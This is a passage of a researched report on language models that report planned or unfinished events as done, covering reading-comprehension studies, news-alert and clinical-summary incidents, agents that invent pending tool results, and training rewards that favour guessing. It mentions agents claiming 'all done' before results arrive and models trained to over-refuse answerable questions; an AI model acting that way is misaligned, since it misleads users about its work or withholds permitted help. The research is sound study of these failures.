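### Models and people reading the same stories

A direct comparison is less favourable to large models. In *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including GPT-4o, 16 short stories from earlier research on human readers. Lena "ran down the stairs" in one version of a story and "was running" down them in another. The model then judged a short statement about whether she was downstairs.

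| Event and statement | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Finished: "Lena downstairs" (true) | 88% | 88% |
| Finished: "Lena not downstairs" (false) | 89% | 93% |
| Unfinished: "Lena downstairs" (false) | 35% | 61% |
| Unfinished: "Lena not downstairs" (true) | 18% | 71% |

Models matched people on finished events but did far worse on unfinished ones. Larger models showed no clear advantage, which is a reason to be cautious about the trend in the Qwen2.5 family. Showing models the sentence without its story didn't solve the problem either.

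The office question is scored as if Lena were still on her way, so a model that answered "Can't decide" lost the point, even though that answer might be reasonable. But only 9% of the models' answers were something other than "True" or "False", so caution can explain only a small part of the difference.

To test how well models use the option to be unsure, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2025), in *CoRE*, asked six models whether a character in a short story had achieved a goal, and allowed "Unsure" as an answer. In one story, a father gives his frightened son a "magic" blanket, and the goal is for the boy to sleep. The researchers scored each kind of answer with F1, which combines the share of the right cases a model finds with how often its choices are correct, and has a maximum of 1.

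When the question described the outcome as completed, as in "Sam slept well", GPT-4o scored 0.46 on "Unsure" and the other models scored between 0 and 0.24. All six models scored at least 0.70 on both "True" and "False". GPT-4o was therefore the best at recognising an open outcome, but it was still much worse at this than at recognising success or failure.

### Is the difference there inside the model?

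Ma and Miyao conclude that models encode the difference between "was building" and "built" but fail to use it when they answer. If they are right, developers would need to fix how a model uses information it already has.

The evidence, however, comes from BERT, a much older and smaller language model than the seven tested. The researchers measured how similar BERT's internal representations of the two verb forms were. They were slightly less similar for creation verbs than for motion verbs, with medians of about 0.75 and 0.78. If the errors came from confusing the two forms, one would expect more errors on motion verbs, but the seven tested models made more on creation verbs.

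This comparison has only four data points, one for each type of verb, and the correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of how Llama or Qwen works internally. A difference between two representations also doesn't show that a model has encoded completion, since "was building" and "built" differ in spelling and length too.

A better test would look inside the models that make the errors. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for related distinctions, between probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They averaged the differences in a model's internal states between pairs of sentences to find a direction for each distinction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at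 least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence, and often much better.

An event can be plausible without having happened. "The board chose Leeds" is plausible but false if the board has not yet decided. But researchers could use the same method with pairs of sentences about finished and unfinished events, and check whether the resulting direction predicts a model's mistakes.

### Planned, possible and actual events in news reports

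Real documents mix events that happened with plans, offers, rumours and predictions. Research on *event factuality* studies how firmly a text presents each event it mentions as real. Saurí and Pustejovsky published an early collection for this purpose, FactBank, in 2009. It records how firmly the author, and any person or organisation the author cites, presents each event as real.

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, give the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer of that sentence presents it as a fact that the company said this, but only the company presents the phasing out as true. Likewise, if an employee writes "Priya says the board has picked Leeds", the assistant can report what Priya says without telling the staff that the firm is moving.

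Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models on FactBank without worked examples. A separate tool found the events, and the models identified whose view each event reflected and labelled how certain the event was. OpenAI's o1 did best on the views of the text's author, with an F1 of 78.9 out of 100, slightly above the 76.6 of an earlier system trained for the task. The best score on the views of people and organisations in the text was only 25.3, from DeepSeek R1.

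Most of that low score came from errors other than completion bias. The researchers counted 326 errors, and in 273 of them R1 had picked the wrong source, missed an event or labelled something that wasn't one. The other 53 were wrong labels, notably "True" or "Probable" for events that the text left open. For example, "Mary offered to buy an apple" doesn't establish whether she bought it. Labelling the purchase "True" is close to reporting that a board has made a decision it is only considering.

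Accuracy on news text can also hide this kind of error, because open events are rare in it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that the training set of MAVEN-FACT, a newer collection, has 73,939 mentions of events in 2,913 articles. Annotators marked 71,274 of these mentions as certain, and 2.1% of those as certain not to have happened. A system that labelled every event as having happened would therefore be right about 94% of the time, while getting every open event wrong.

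### "We are considering" and "we are about to"

An employee is more likely to write "we are considering Leeds" than a sentence like the gazebo one. Considering is an activity, so "the board was considering Leeds" implies that the board considered it. A model that only turned "was doing" into "did" would not conclude that "the board chose Leeds", because that requires a different verb. The high error rates on ImperfectiveNLI may therefore exaggerate the risk with "considering".

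"We are about to sign the lease" is a different case because the signing has not begun. Pruś and colleagues dropped "find a parking spot" from their second study for a related reason. They thought a native speaker mentioning an interruption would say "I was about to find a parking spot" instead of "I was finding a parking spot."

The progressive can also describe an event that was only planned. *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases*, a thesis on answering questions from records of past events, points out that "John was running" sometimes means that John was going to run, in which case he may never have run. "The firm was moving to Leeds" could describe a move already under way or a plan that the board dropped before the move began. An assistant would need the rest of the message to tell which.

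Other verb forms show more clearly whether an event has happened. *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment* (2019) explains that "Elizabeth has gone to Meryton" allows a reader to infer that she is there now. An event described with "will" may not happen, so a reader can infer its consequences only when common sense suggests that things almost always turn out that way. A reader can therefore tell which rent belongs in the staff note from "the board has chosen Leeds", but not from "the board will choose Leeds".

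Of these examples, "The board is choosing between Leeds and Bristol" is the closest to the phrases that researchers have tested. GPT-4 never inferred from "I was choosing between two options" that the speaker had chosen. But the researchers asked it directly whether that conclusion necessarily followed, and someone who asks for the new rent doesn't raise that question.

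## What errors of this kind appear in products and at work?

Products built on language models summarise news alerts, write up phone calls and meetings, and carry out tasks such as making bookings. Much of the text they handle describes things still in progress, so they have many opportunities to report an outcome too early. Published cases show that this happens outside tests, sometimes where it could harm a patient. The cases don't show how often, because people publicise false alerts but not accurate ones.

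### A world champion before the final

On 2 January 2025, the darts player Luke Littler won a semi-final at the PDC World Championship. The next day, before the final that evening, some users of the BBC News app saw an iPhone notification that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship".

The wording came from Apple Intelligence, the AI software on newer iPhones, which condenses missed notifications into a single message. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, the software was summarising a story about the semi-final. It got the other two items in the message right, one about an arrest attempt in South Korea and one about flu.

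Littler went on to beat Michael van Gerwen 7–3 and lifted the trophy just before ten o'clock that night, as the BBC (2025) reported live. The alert was therefore false when it appeared and became true only when he won.

That day, the same feature also gave BBC Sport app users a summary that correctly had Littler facing van Gerwen in the final, but wrongly stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The two summaries probably condensed different headlines, so small differences in the source text may affect whether the error appears.

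The software developer Simon Willison (2024) described an earlier case, in which Apple's feature shortened a New York Times headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison understood that the model ran on the phone and had about 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of the models that treated the carpenter's gazebo as finished. Both alerts look like completion bias, but lack of space may matter just as much. The words "semi-final" and "warrant" show that each matter is still open, so a summary that leaves them out reports a different event.

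The BBC had already complained in December about an alert claiming that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. In January, after the Littler alert and another error involving the Washington Post, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple restored them that July in a test version of the iPhone software, in italics and with a label naming Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). 9to5Mac adds that people who turn them on for the first time see a warning in red about possible errors. That warning applies equally to every summary, so it would not have shown readers of the Littler alert that the match had not started.

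At the time of the Littler alert, Apple had not disclosed how many complaints it had received. Outsiders can't easily count the errors either, because each phone summarizes whatever notifications are waiting on it. Two bad headlines show that the fault reached the public, but we can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many summaries were produced.

### Answers to news questions

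*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a much larger study of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, describes hardly any errors of this kind, though it wasn't designed to find them. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

A companion guide, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), lists "claiming that future events... have already happened" as an error. But in both of its real examples under that heading, the assistant described a past event as still to come. In one, Copilot wrote in June 2025 that two astronauts were expected back on Earth in February, although they had already returned.

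Two other answers are closer to this kind of error. Czech law neither bans nor permits surrogacy, but Perplexity reported a ban. After an earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% chance that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Gemini wrote only that the toll could exceed 10,000, without giving the probability.

The researchers chose their 30 shared questions well in advance, and they acknowledge that this made fast-moving stories, in which most facts are not yet established, less likely to appear. However, one BBC journalist complained that when nobody knew the answer to a question, Gemini filled the gap with explanation instead of replying with a simple "we don't know".

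### Drugs that a doctor had ready

A doctor at a small hospital may phone a larger one to arrange the transfer of a patient with a suspected heart attack. The specialist who accepts the patient is not always the one who treats them on arrival, and the treating doctor can't easily access the recording of the call. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could write useful summaries of these calls.

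They used 31 calls to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from the first half of 2024. OpenAI's Whisper software transcribed the calls, and GPT-4o summarised each transcript under six fixed headings:

- a general summary
- medications administered "thus far"
- minutes since the chest pain started
- findings from the heart tracing
- lab results that had returned
- vital signs

Two junior doctors, from a group of seven, then listened to each call and scored its summary from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness.

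Several times, the referring doctor mentioned a drug they were considering or had ready, and GPT-4o recorded it as given. This is one of the closest real parallels to the office question. GPT-4o should have left these drugs out, because the prompt asked only for drugs already given. But the prompt had no heading for drugs still under discussion, which may have encouraged the error.

If a summary wrongly says that a patient has had a drug, a doctor who reads it may decide not to give the drug. Wrenn and colleagues point out that nothing else in the summary would reveal the mistake. If a summary calls a patient stable, the blood pressure printed below may suggest otherwise, but no such figure shows whether somebody gave a drug.

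The researchers did not count these errors. They found them in the raters' optional written comments, so others may have gone unrecorded. The scores also give little indication of how common the errors were. Summaries averaged 4.4 out of 5 for being free of hallucinations, but raters also took marks off when a summary made a sensible inference, such as judging a patient's circulation from a description of them as pale and sweating.

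The raters also disagreed a good deal. They gave the same score 62% of the time, but when scores average 4.6 out of 5, two people will often match by chance. Weighted kappa, which allows for this, averaged only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a related error, seven of the 31 summaries included a time that nobody had mentioned on the call, either the time of day or how long ago the pain had started. The pain did start at a particular moment, so the fact was missing rather than unsettled, but the habit of filling in a requested value looks much the same.

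### Notes written after the visit

A doctor on the phone is often describing treatment as it happens. By the time a patient leaves an emergency department, most decisions about the visit have been made, so a summary has fewer undecided questions to get wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summarise doctors' notes from 100 such visits in San Francisco. They instructed the models not to add anything that wasn't in the note.

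Emergency doctors checked every summary. They found no errors in 33% of GPT-4's summaries. The table shows the types of GPT-4 error about whether something had been done or decided.

| Type of error | Reviewer's example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong account of treatment | The doctor ordered acetaminophen (paracetamol), but the patient never got it | 1 |
| Made-up treatment | The patient did not receive the nitro spray in the summary | 3 |
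| Made-up specialist follow-up | The note did not mention the rheumatology and neurology follow-up in the summary | 11 |
| Interim plan given as the final one | The summary had the patient waiting for lab results and psychiatric advice, but the final plan was "safe for discharge" | 2 |
| Wrong follow-up details | The summary advised the patient to arrange appointments that were already in the diary | 3 |

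Only one of the 100 summaries, the acetaminophen case, clearly reports an order as if it had been carried out. The nitro spray may be another, but the reviewer's comment doesn't show whether anyone had ordered it. The specialist follow-up is closer to an invented outcome, because a referral is a decision and the notes recorded none.

The last two rows are closer to the opposite mistake, which is to report a settled question as still open. At a change of shift, a doctor planned to wait for test results and advice. Somebody later decided that the patient could go home, but GPT-4 reported the earlier plan as if it still stood. A model that became more cautious about outcomes in general could make more of these errors.

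Most of the errors were minor. GPT-4's averaged 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, and only three scored 4 or more. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, which sometimes took out medical information too. The worst error, which scored 6, occurred when GPT-4 filled one such gap with vertigo "likely due to a stroke", though the actual diagnosis was migraine. Filling in removed text was the most common type of made-up content, with 15 cases, and it would not happen with intact notes.

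The error rates for the transfer calls and the emergency notes couldn't be compared even if the count for the calls weren't missing. One error in 100 summaries could be a good or a bad result, depending on how many orders the original notes left unfulfilled. A useful rate would require counting every drug, test and plan that the source text left open, and how many of those the summary reported as done.

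### Why software may miss these errors

Suppose a hospital note records that a surgeon has removed a lump and that the pathology report is pending. A summary that calls the lump benign may turn out to be right, but *AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) would still classify the claim as a hallucination, because its definition includes any statement that the patient's record doesn't support, however plausible.

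Their system writes a draft summary and then checks each sentence in two ways. The first check uses the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. It measures what share of the attention fell on the patient's notes rather than on the summary written so far. A low share suggests the model was not relying on the notes.

That check alone would probably miss the error if the model wrote "received" about a drug that was only ready to give. Because the notes mention the drug, the model could attend closely to them and still make this mistake. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that attention doesn't establish whether the notes support a sentence, so their second check asks a language model whether they do. The difference between "ready" and "received" should matter in that check.

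The system also shortens the notes before drafting by ranking the sentences and keeping only the top ones. If "pathology is pending" were dropped, nothing in the shortened notes would show that a result was still outstanding. The second check uses the full notes, so it could catch the mistake. Piya and Beheshti report better factual accuracy than with a single unchecked draft, but that result covers all kinds of unsupported statements, not just outcomes stated before they were known.

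### Proposals in meeting summaries

Many office workers now get AI summaries of meetings they missed. Suppose a director remarks that Leeds looks best and the discussion moves on without a decision. If the summary reads "The board agreed on Leeds", the employee writing the staff note has what looks like an official record of a decision.

Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024), in *What's under the hood*, reviewed research on meeting summaries and sorted the errors into eight types. A decision that the summary leaves out counts as missing information. A decision that it adds has no type of its own and could fit under either of two:

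- "Incorrect reasoning" covers conclusions that the discussion doesn't support.
- "Hallucination" covers events that never took place, as well as distorted accounts of events that did.

One person might label the agreement on Leeds as a faulty conclusion from the director's remark, and another might label it as an event that never happened. Four graduate students used these error types to label 175 summaries by GPT-3.5 and four other models that are now old. Because the types are broad, the results can't show how many proposals the models turned into decisions.

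Automatic scoring would not fill this gap. The usual score, ROUGE, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. "The board chose Leeds over Bristol" shares four of its six words with "The board discussed Leeds and Bristol", although only the first reports a decision. Kirstein and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the students' labels. In about a third of the combinations of score and error type, the score either stayed the same or rose when the error was present. Some scores rose when a summary contained hallucinations.

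A human note-taker can find this hard too. If the chair says "Leeds, then, unless anyone objects" and nobody does, the meeting has chosen Leeds, but if a junior manager says it, the question may still be open. Kirstein and colleagues list speakers' roles and unspoken knowledge about the organisation among the main difficulties in summarising meetings, and a transcript may contain little evidence of either.

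### Requests that have not come back

An AI *agent* is a system in which a language model takes actions as well as writing replies. It acts through *tool calls*, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a van booking with a date and a size, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text. The result can take a fraction of a second or several days to arrive. Some systems pause the model until then, while others let it continue the conversation or do other work.

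While the agent waits, its context shows that it has sent the request but not the result. If the employee asks whether the van for the office move is booked, a good reply is "I've sent the request, but the hire company has not confirmed it yet." If the agent said the van was booked or gave a confirmation number, it would be inventing an outcome. Saying the booking had failed would be just as unfounded, and an agent that assumed failure might send the request again and book two vans.

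Sometimes the answer is already in a database, but the agent has not received it yet. The agent should reply in much the same way, except that it can usually expect the result soon.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncTool*, tested how 19 models handle such delays. Each of the 712 test cases contains two or three separate tasks. Within a task, later calls depend on earlier ones, so the model has to make them in a fixed order. After a call, the model receives a notice that the result is not available yet. It can then work on another task and return to the first when the result arrives.

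Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous one had returned. Sometimes they also made up details for the new call, based on what they assumed the result would be. Suppose an agent asks for the price of a van and sends the payment before the reply comes back. The amount is invented and, unlike the £42,000 in a draft note, might not be seen by anyone before the money has gone. Stronger models were better at recognising that one call depended on another, and they did other work while they waited.

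A model solved a case only if it made the right calls in every task and left all the files and records in the right state. GPT-4.1 solved 38% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 32%, and GPT-5 31%, while Llama 3.1 8B solved 1%. The strict marking explains much of why these scores are low. GPT-4.1 completed 67% of the individual tasks, and if its successes were independent, it would solve about 45% of the cases with two tasks and 30% of those with three.

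The scores also don't measure how often agents invent results, because models lost marks for other reasons too, such as forgetting a task or using a tool that belonged to a different task. The marking covers only the agent's calls and their effects, so an agent that told the user "all done" halfway through the wait would lose no marks as long as it went on to make the right calls.

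## Why do models supply an outcome that does not exist?

Researchers have proposed several causes, and some have much better evidence than others. They have tested two by changing the suspected cause and checking whether the behaviour changes: the rewards that developers use in training, and a weak connection between noticing that information is missing and declining to answer. The evidence for three other causes is mostly indirect: the habits of written text, questions that take an outcome for granted, and forms with a space to fill. Nearly all the experiments use maths problems or quiz questions, so their results apply only partly to a decision that a board has yet to make.

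### Text written after the event

People mostly write about decisions after making them. A firm announces a new office after signing the lease, and few people report that a board hasn't voted yet. A model trained on such text may assign a higher probability to "the firm chose Leeds" than to "the firm has not chosen". Ma and Miyao suspected a similar cause when models treated the unfinished gazebo as built. The MAVEN-FACT news collection is consistent with this explanation, since nearly all the events in it had happened.

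This is only an inference from what texts contain. Researchers could test it by training otherwise identical small models on text with different shares of unfinished projects, and then giving each model the office question.

There is also a mathematical argument that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their 2025 paper that appeared in Nature, use the model as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. The judge sees a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors. Let err be the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_judge the share of statements that the judge gets wrong. Then

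err ≥ 2 × err_judge − V/E − δ

where V and E are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text. The last two terms are often small. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for one right one, for example, and pretraining tends to reduce δ. A model will therefore make many errors on subjects where it can't tell valid statements from invalid ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

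The model can't learn the board's choice from its training text, just as it can't learn an unlisted birthday. But to help the employee, it only has to infer from "the board votes on Thursday" that the board hasn't chosen yet. That inference follows a regular pattern, like spelling, which the model could learn from many examples. The theory explains why a model can't know the rent, but it doesn't imply that the model must invent an outcome.

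When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The researchers attribute such errors to a model that is poorly suited to the task, so a better model can avoid them.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers try to reduce false statements in post-training, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this effort. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score it below a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

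The table shows how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, with and without an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

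Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 mini, even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5 mini did slightly better. Its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

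p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3, and for 90% it is 9.

Such a penalty discourages weak guesses, but it doesn't distinguish a forecast from a fact. Suppose a model is 80% sure on Tuesday that the board will choose Leeds, and the test checks its answer against Friday's minutes. Even with a penalty of 3 points, the model should still answer "Leeds". To discourage invented outcomes, the test would have to count "the board has not chosen yet" as the right answer for Tuesday.

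The researchers also tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, because the model's accuracy also fell, from 49% to 42%.

This shows that common scores favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers use these scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, which keeps models guessing. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models under different scoring systems. GPT-5 mini declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions without any instruction about scoring, so developers can evidently resist the pressure to reward guessing.

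### What the scoring argument implies for open questions

The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a real training set. Suppose a model earns a point for each right answer to an answerable question and for each abstention on an open question, and nothing otherwise. It gets 90% of answerable questions right but can't tell which questions are open. If a share q of the questions is answerable, always answering earns an average of 0.9q points per question, and always abstaining earns 1 − q. Answering pays better when

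0.9q > 1 − q, or q > 1/1.9 ≈ 53%.

If more than about 53% of the training questions have answers, the model does best by answering everything, including the open ones.

A model that can partly tell open questions from answerable ones does best by abstaining only when it puts the chance that a question is answerable below 53%. If one training question in ten is open, the wording of a message has to be about eight times as likely in an open question as in an answerable one for abstaining to be the better choice. If one in a hundred is open, it has to be about 89 times as likely. "The board votes on Thursday" might well be a strong enough clue in both cases, but "we're leaning towards Leeds" might not.

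### Models that know the rules and still answer

Telling models how their answers will be scored has less effect than one might expect. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions with the scoring rule in the prompt. In the most extreme version, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer and a refusal both scored zero. Refusing could never score worse than answering, yet the models refused only 6% to 42% of a set of difficult science questions.

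The models did much better in a gambling game with the same points but no question to answer, where they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could apply the rule on its own but often failed to do so while answering a question. Wu and colleagues found that scores improved when they used separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to refuse. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, answering had a positive expected score only above about 89% confidence. With separate prompts, GPT-4o's average score on the science questions under this rule rose from −3.21 to −0.05, and the reasoning model o3-mini's rose from −1.74 to −0.52. Both were still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored.

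Newer models have the same problem to some degree. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with a stated penalty for wrong answers. All four abstained more often when the penalty was higher. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Both experiments changed the prompt but not the training. They show that the tendency to answer persists even when it is disadvantageous, but not where it came from.

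### Reinforcement learning

The best evidence about training comes from experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" could never earn a point.

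After training, all four models tested refused less often on each of three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers call this drop the "hallucination tax".

In one of their problems, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the model has to find the erased number from the average of the rest. The researchers removed the information that the list starts at 1, so the problem no longer has a single answer. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

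Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a point. The table compares the two versions on unanswerable word problems and on ordinary maths problems (MATH-500).

| Model | Refused: ordinary training | Refused: with 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy: ordinary training | MATH-500 accuracy: with 10% unanswerable |
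|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 70% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 70% | 70% |

This is strong evidence that the choice of training questions can cause models to answer too readily, because the researchers changed little else. The result also fits the illustration above, which uses the same reward. When 1% of the training problems were unanswerable, refusals stayed low in all four models. At 10%, three of the four learned to refuse, presumably because they could tell unanswerable problems from answerable ones. The smallest model needed 30%. However, 1% may have been too few examples to learn from.

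The benefits may be smaller than they look. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. But the researchers included no answerable factual questions for comparison, so the model may have started refusing factual questions in general. Accuracy also fell on some other maths tests, by up to 10 percentage points on one set of 40 problems. The researchers also checked a sample of the unanswerable problems, which o3-mini had written, and found that about 13% were faulty.

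Later studies test the same cause from the other side by rewarding abstention:

- Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used reinforcement learning on problems with missing information. The share on which Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained rose from 21.1% to 63.6%.
- *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.
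- *TIAR* (2026) describes earlier work by Wei and colleagues, in which separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions cut hallucinations by 19.1%.
- *Abstain-R1* (2026) goes a step further by also rewarding the model for a useful explanation after it declines.

Together with the hallucination tax, these results show that rewards can make models abstain more or less often. They may also help explain the average 24-point drop in abstention that AbstentionBench found for two reasoning models, although their developers trained them on another model's written reasoning instead of using reinforcement learning directly.

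Human preferences could have a similar effect. Some developers train a *reward model* to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores in reinforcement learning. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers. If so, "Your rent will be £42,000" could score higher than a reply about Thursday's vote. Herlihy and colleagues suspected something similar about raters, but neither argument rests on an experiment with unsettled questions.

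### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model may invent an answer even after detecting that information is missing. Gu and colleagues had a second model read the first model's written reasoning and judge whether it had detected the gap. After the reinforcement learning described above, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected missing information in 77.8% of cases but abstained in only 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it detected the gap and still didn't abstain. It detected nothing missing in the other 22%, so failed detection remained a large part of the problem.

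Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it wasn't. These models almost always abstained when they noticed missing information. This supports the idea that noticing and abstaining are partly separate skills. Aggarwal's models showed a similar gap. They often gave a probability for events that they called unpredictable when asked to classify them first.

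Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked inside five open reasoning models for signs that they recognised when a problem was unanswerable. They used maths problems from the hallucination-tax study and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models often failed without inventing an answer. In the main test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems, made up an answer to 28%, and was still reasoning when it reached the length limit on the other 55%. Given a problem that used an undefined operation, one model wrote that the problem might lack information but kept trying to guess what the operation was.

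The researchers interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the model would otherwise have kept going without reaching a conclusion, it correctly abstained at one of these points. Many models could also explain what was missing. These explanations are weaker evidence that the models recognized the question was unanswerable, because the researchers had told them so by asking why it was.

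They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. For most of the models, the probe was right more than 80% of the time by the end of the model's reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activity contains information about whether a problem is answerable, but not that the model uses it. Late in the reasoning, the probe may partly be detecting doubts that the model has already written down.

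The proposed remedy uses the probe while the model reasons. When the probe indicates that a problem is probably unanswerable, the system ends the reasoning early and inserts a warning that information may be missing. The warning tells the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined. The table shows the effect of stopping early with and without the warning.

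| Model | Abstained: unaltered | Abstained: stopped early | Abstained: stopped with warning | Invented an answer: unaltered | Invented an answer: stopped early | Invented an answer: stopped with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 26% | 61% | 28% | 33% | 16% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 44% | 74% | 25% | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 59% | 75% | 17% | 30% | 12% |

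Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points in any of the five models, so the warning rarely stopped a model from solving a problem it could otherwise solve. The remedy shows that these models can abstain when prompted at the right moment. It doesn't prove the title's claim that they "err knowingly", because the probe was trained on labelled examples to recognise unanswerable problems, and the warning therefore gave the models a judgment they might not have reached on their own.

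In all of these problems, somebody removed or altered information that the solution needs. The office message is complete, but the board hasn't acted yet. A model might find that easier to notice than missing or altered information, because the message mentions the vote, or harder, because the message also includes two plausible rents.

### Questions that take an outcome for granted

The question "What was the final price?" presupposes that the buyer and seller agreed on one. A reply often repeats the wording of the question, and after "The final price was" the most likely continuation is a figure. If the buyer and seller are still negotiating, the model has to correct the user's assumption before it can give a useful answer.

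Kalai and colleagues describe a similar effect with the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", which a pretrained model may complete with an invented date. But they also warn against blaming the opening words alone, since people produce one word at a time too. The opening "The final price was" may make a figure more likely, but a speaker can still finish the sentence with "never agreed".

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", which presupposes that the letters stand for something. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but the researchers didn't try a neutral version of the question, so the example doesn't show how much the wording contributed to the errors and how much was due to a lack of knowledge.

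False premises were also the hardest scenario in AbstentionBench for Llama 3.1 8B, but most of those premises will never become true. A closer test would give a model the employee's message followed by either "Which office did the board choose?" or "Has the board chosen an office yet?" If the model invented a choice more often after the first question, the difference would be due to the wording.

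### Forms with a space to fill

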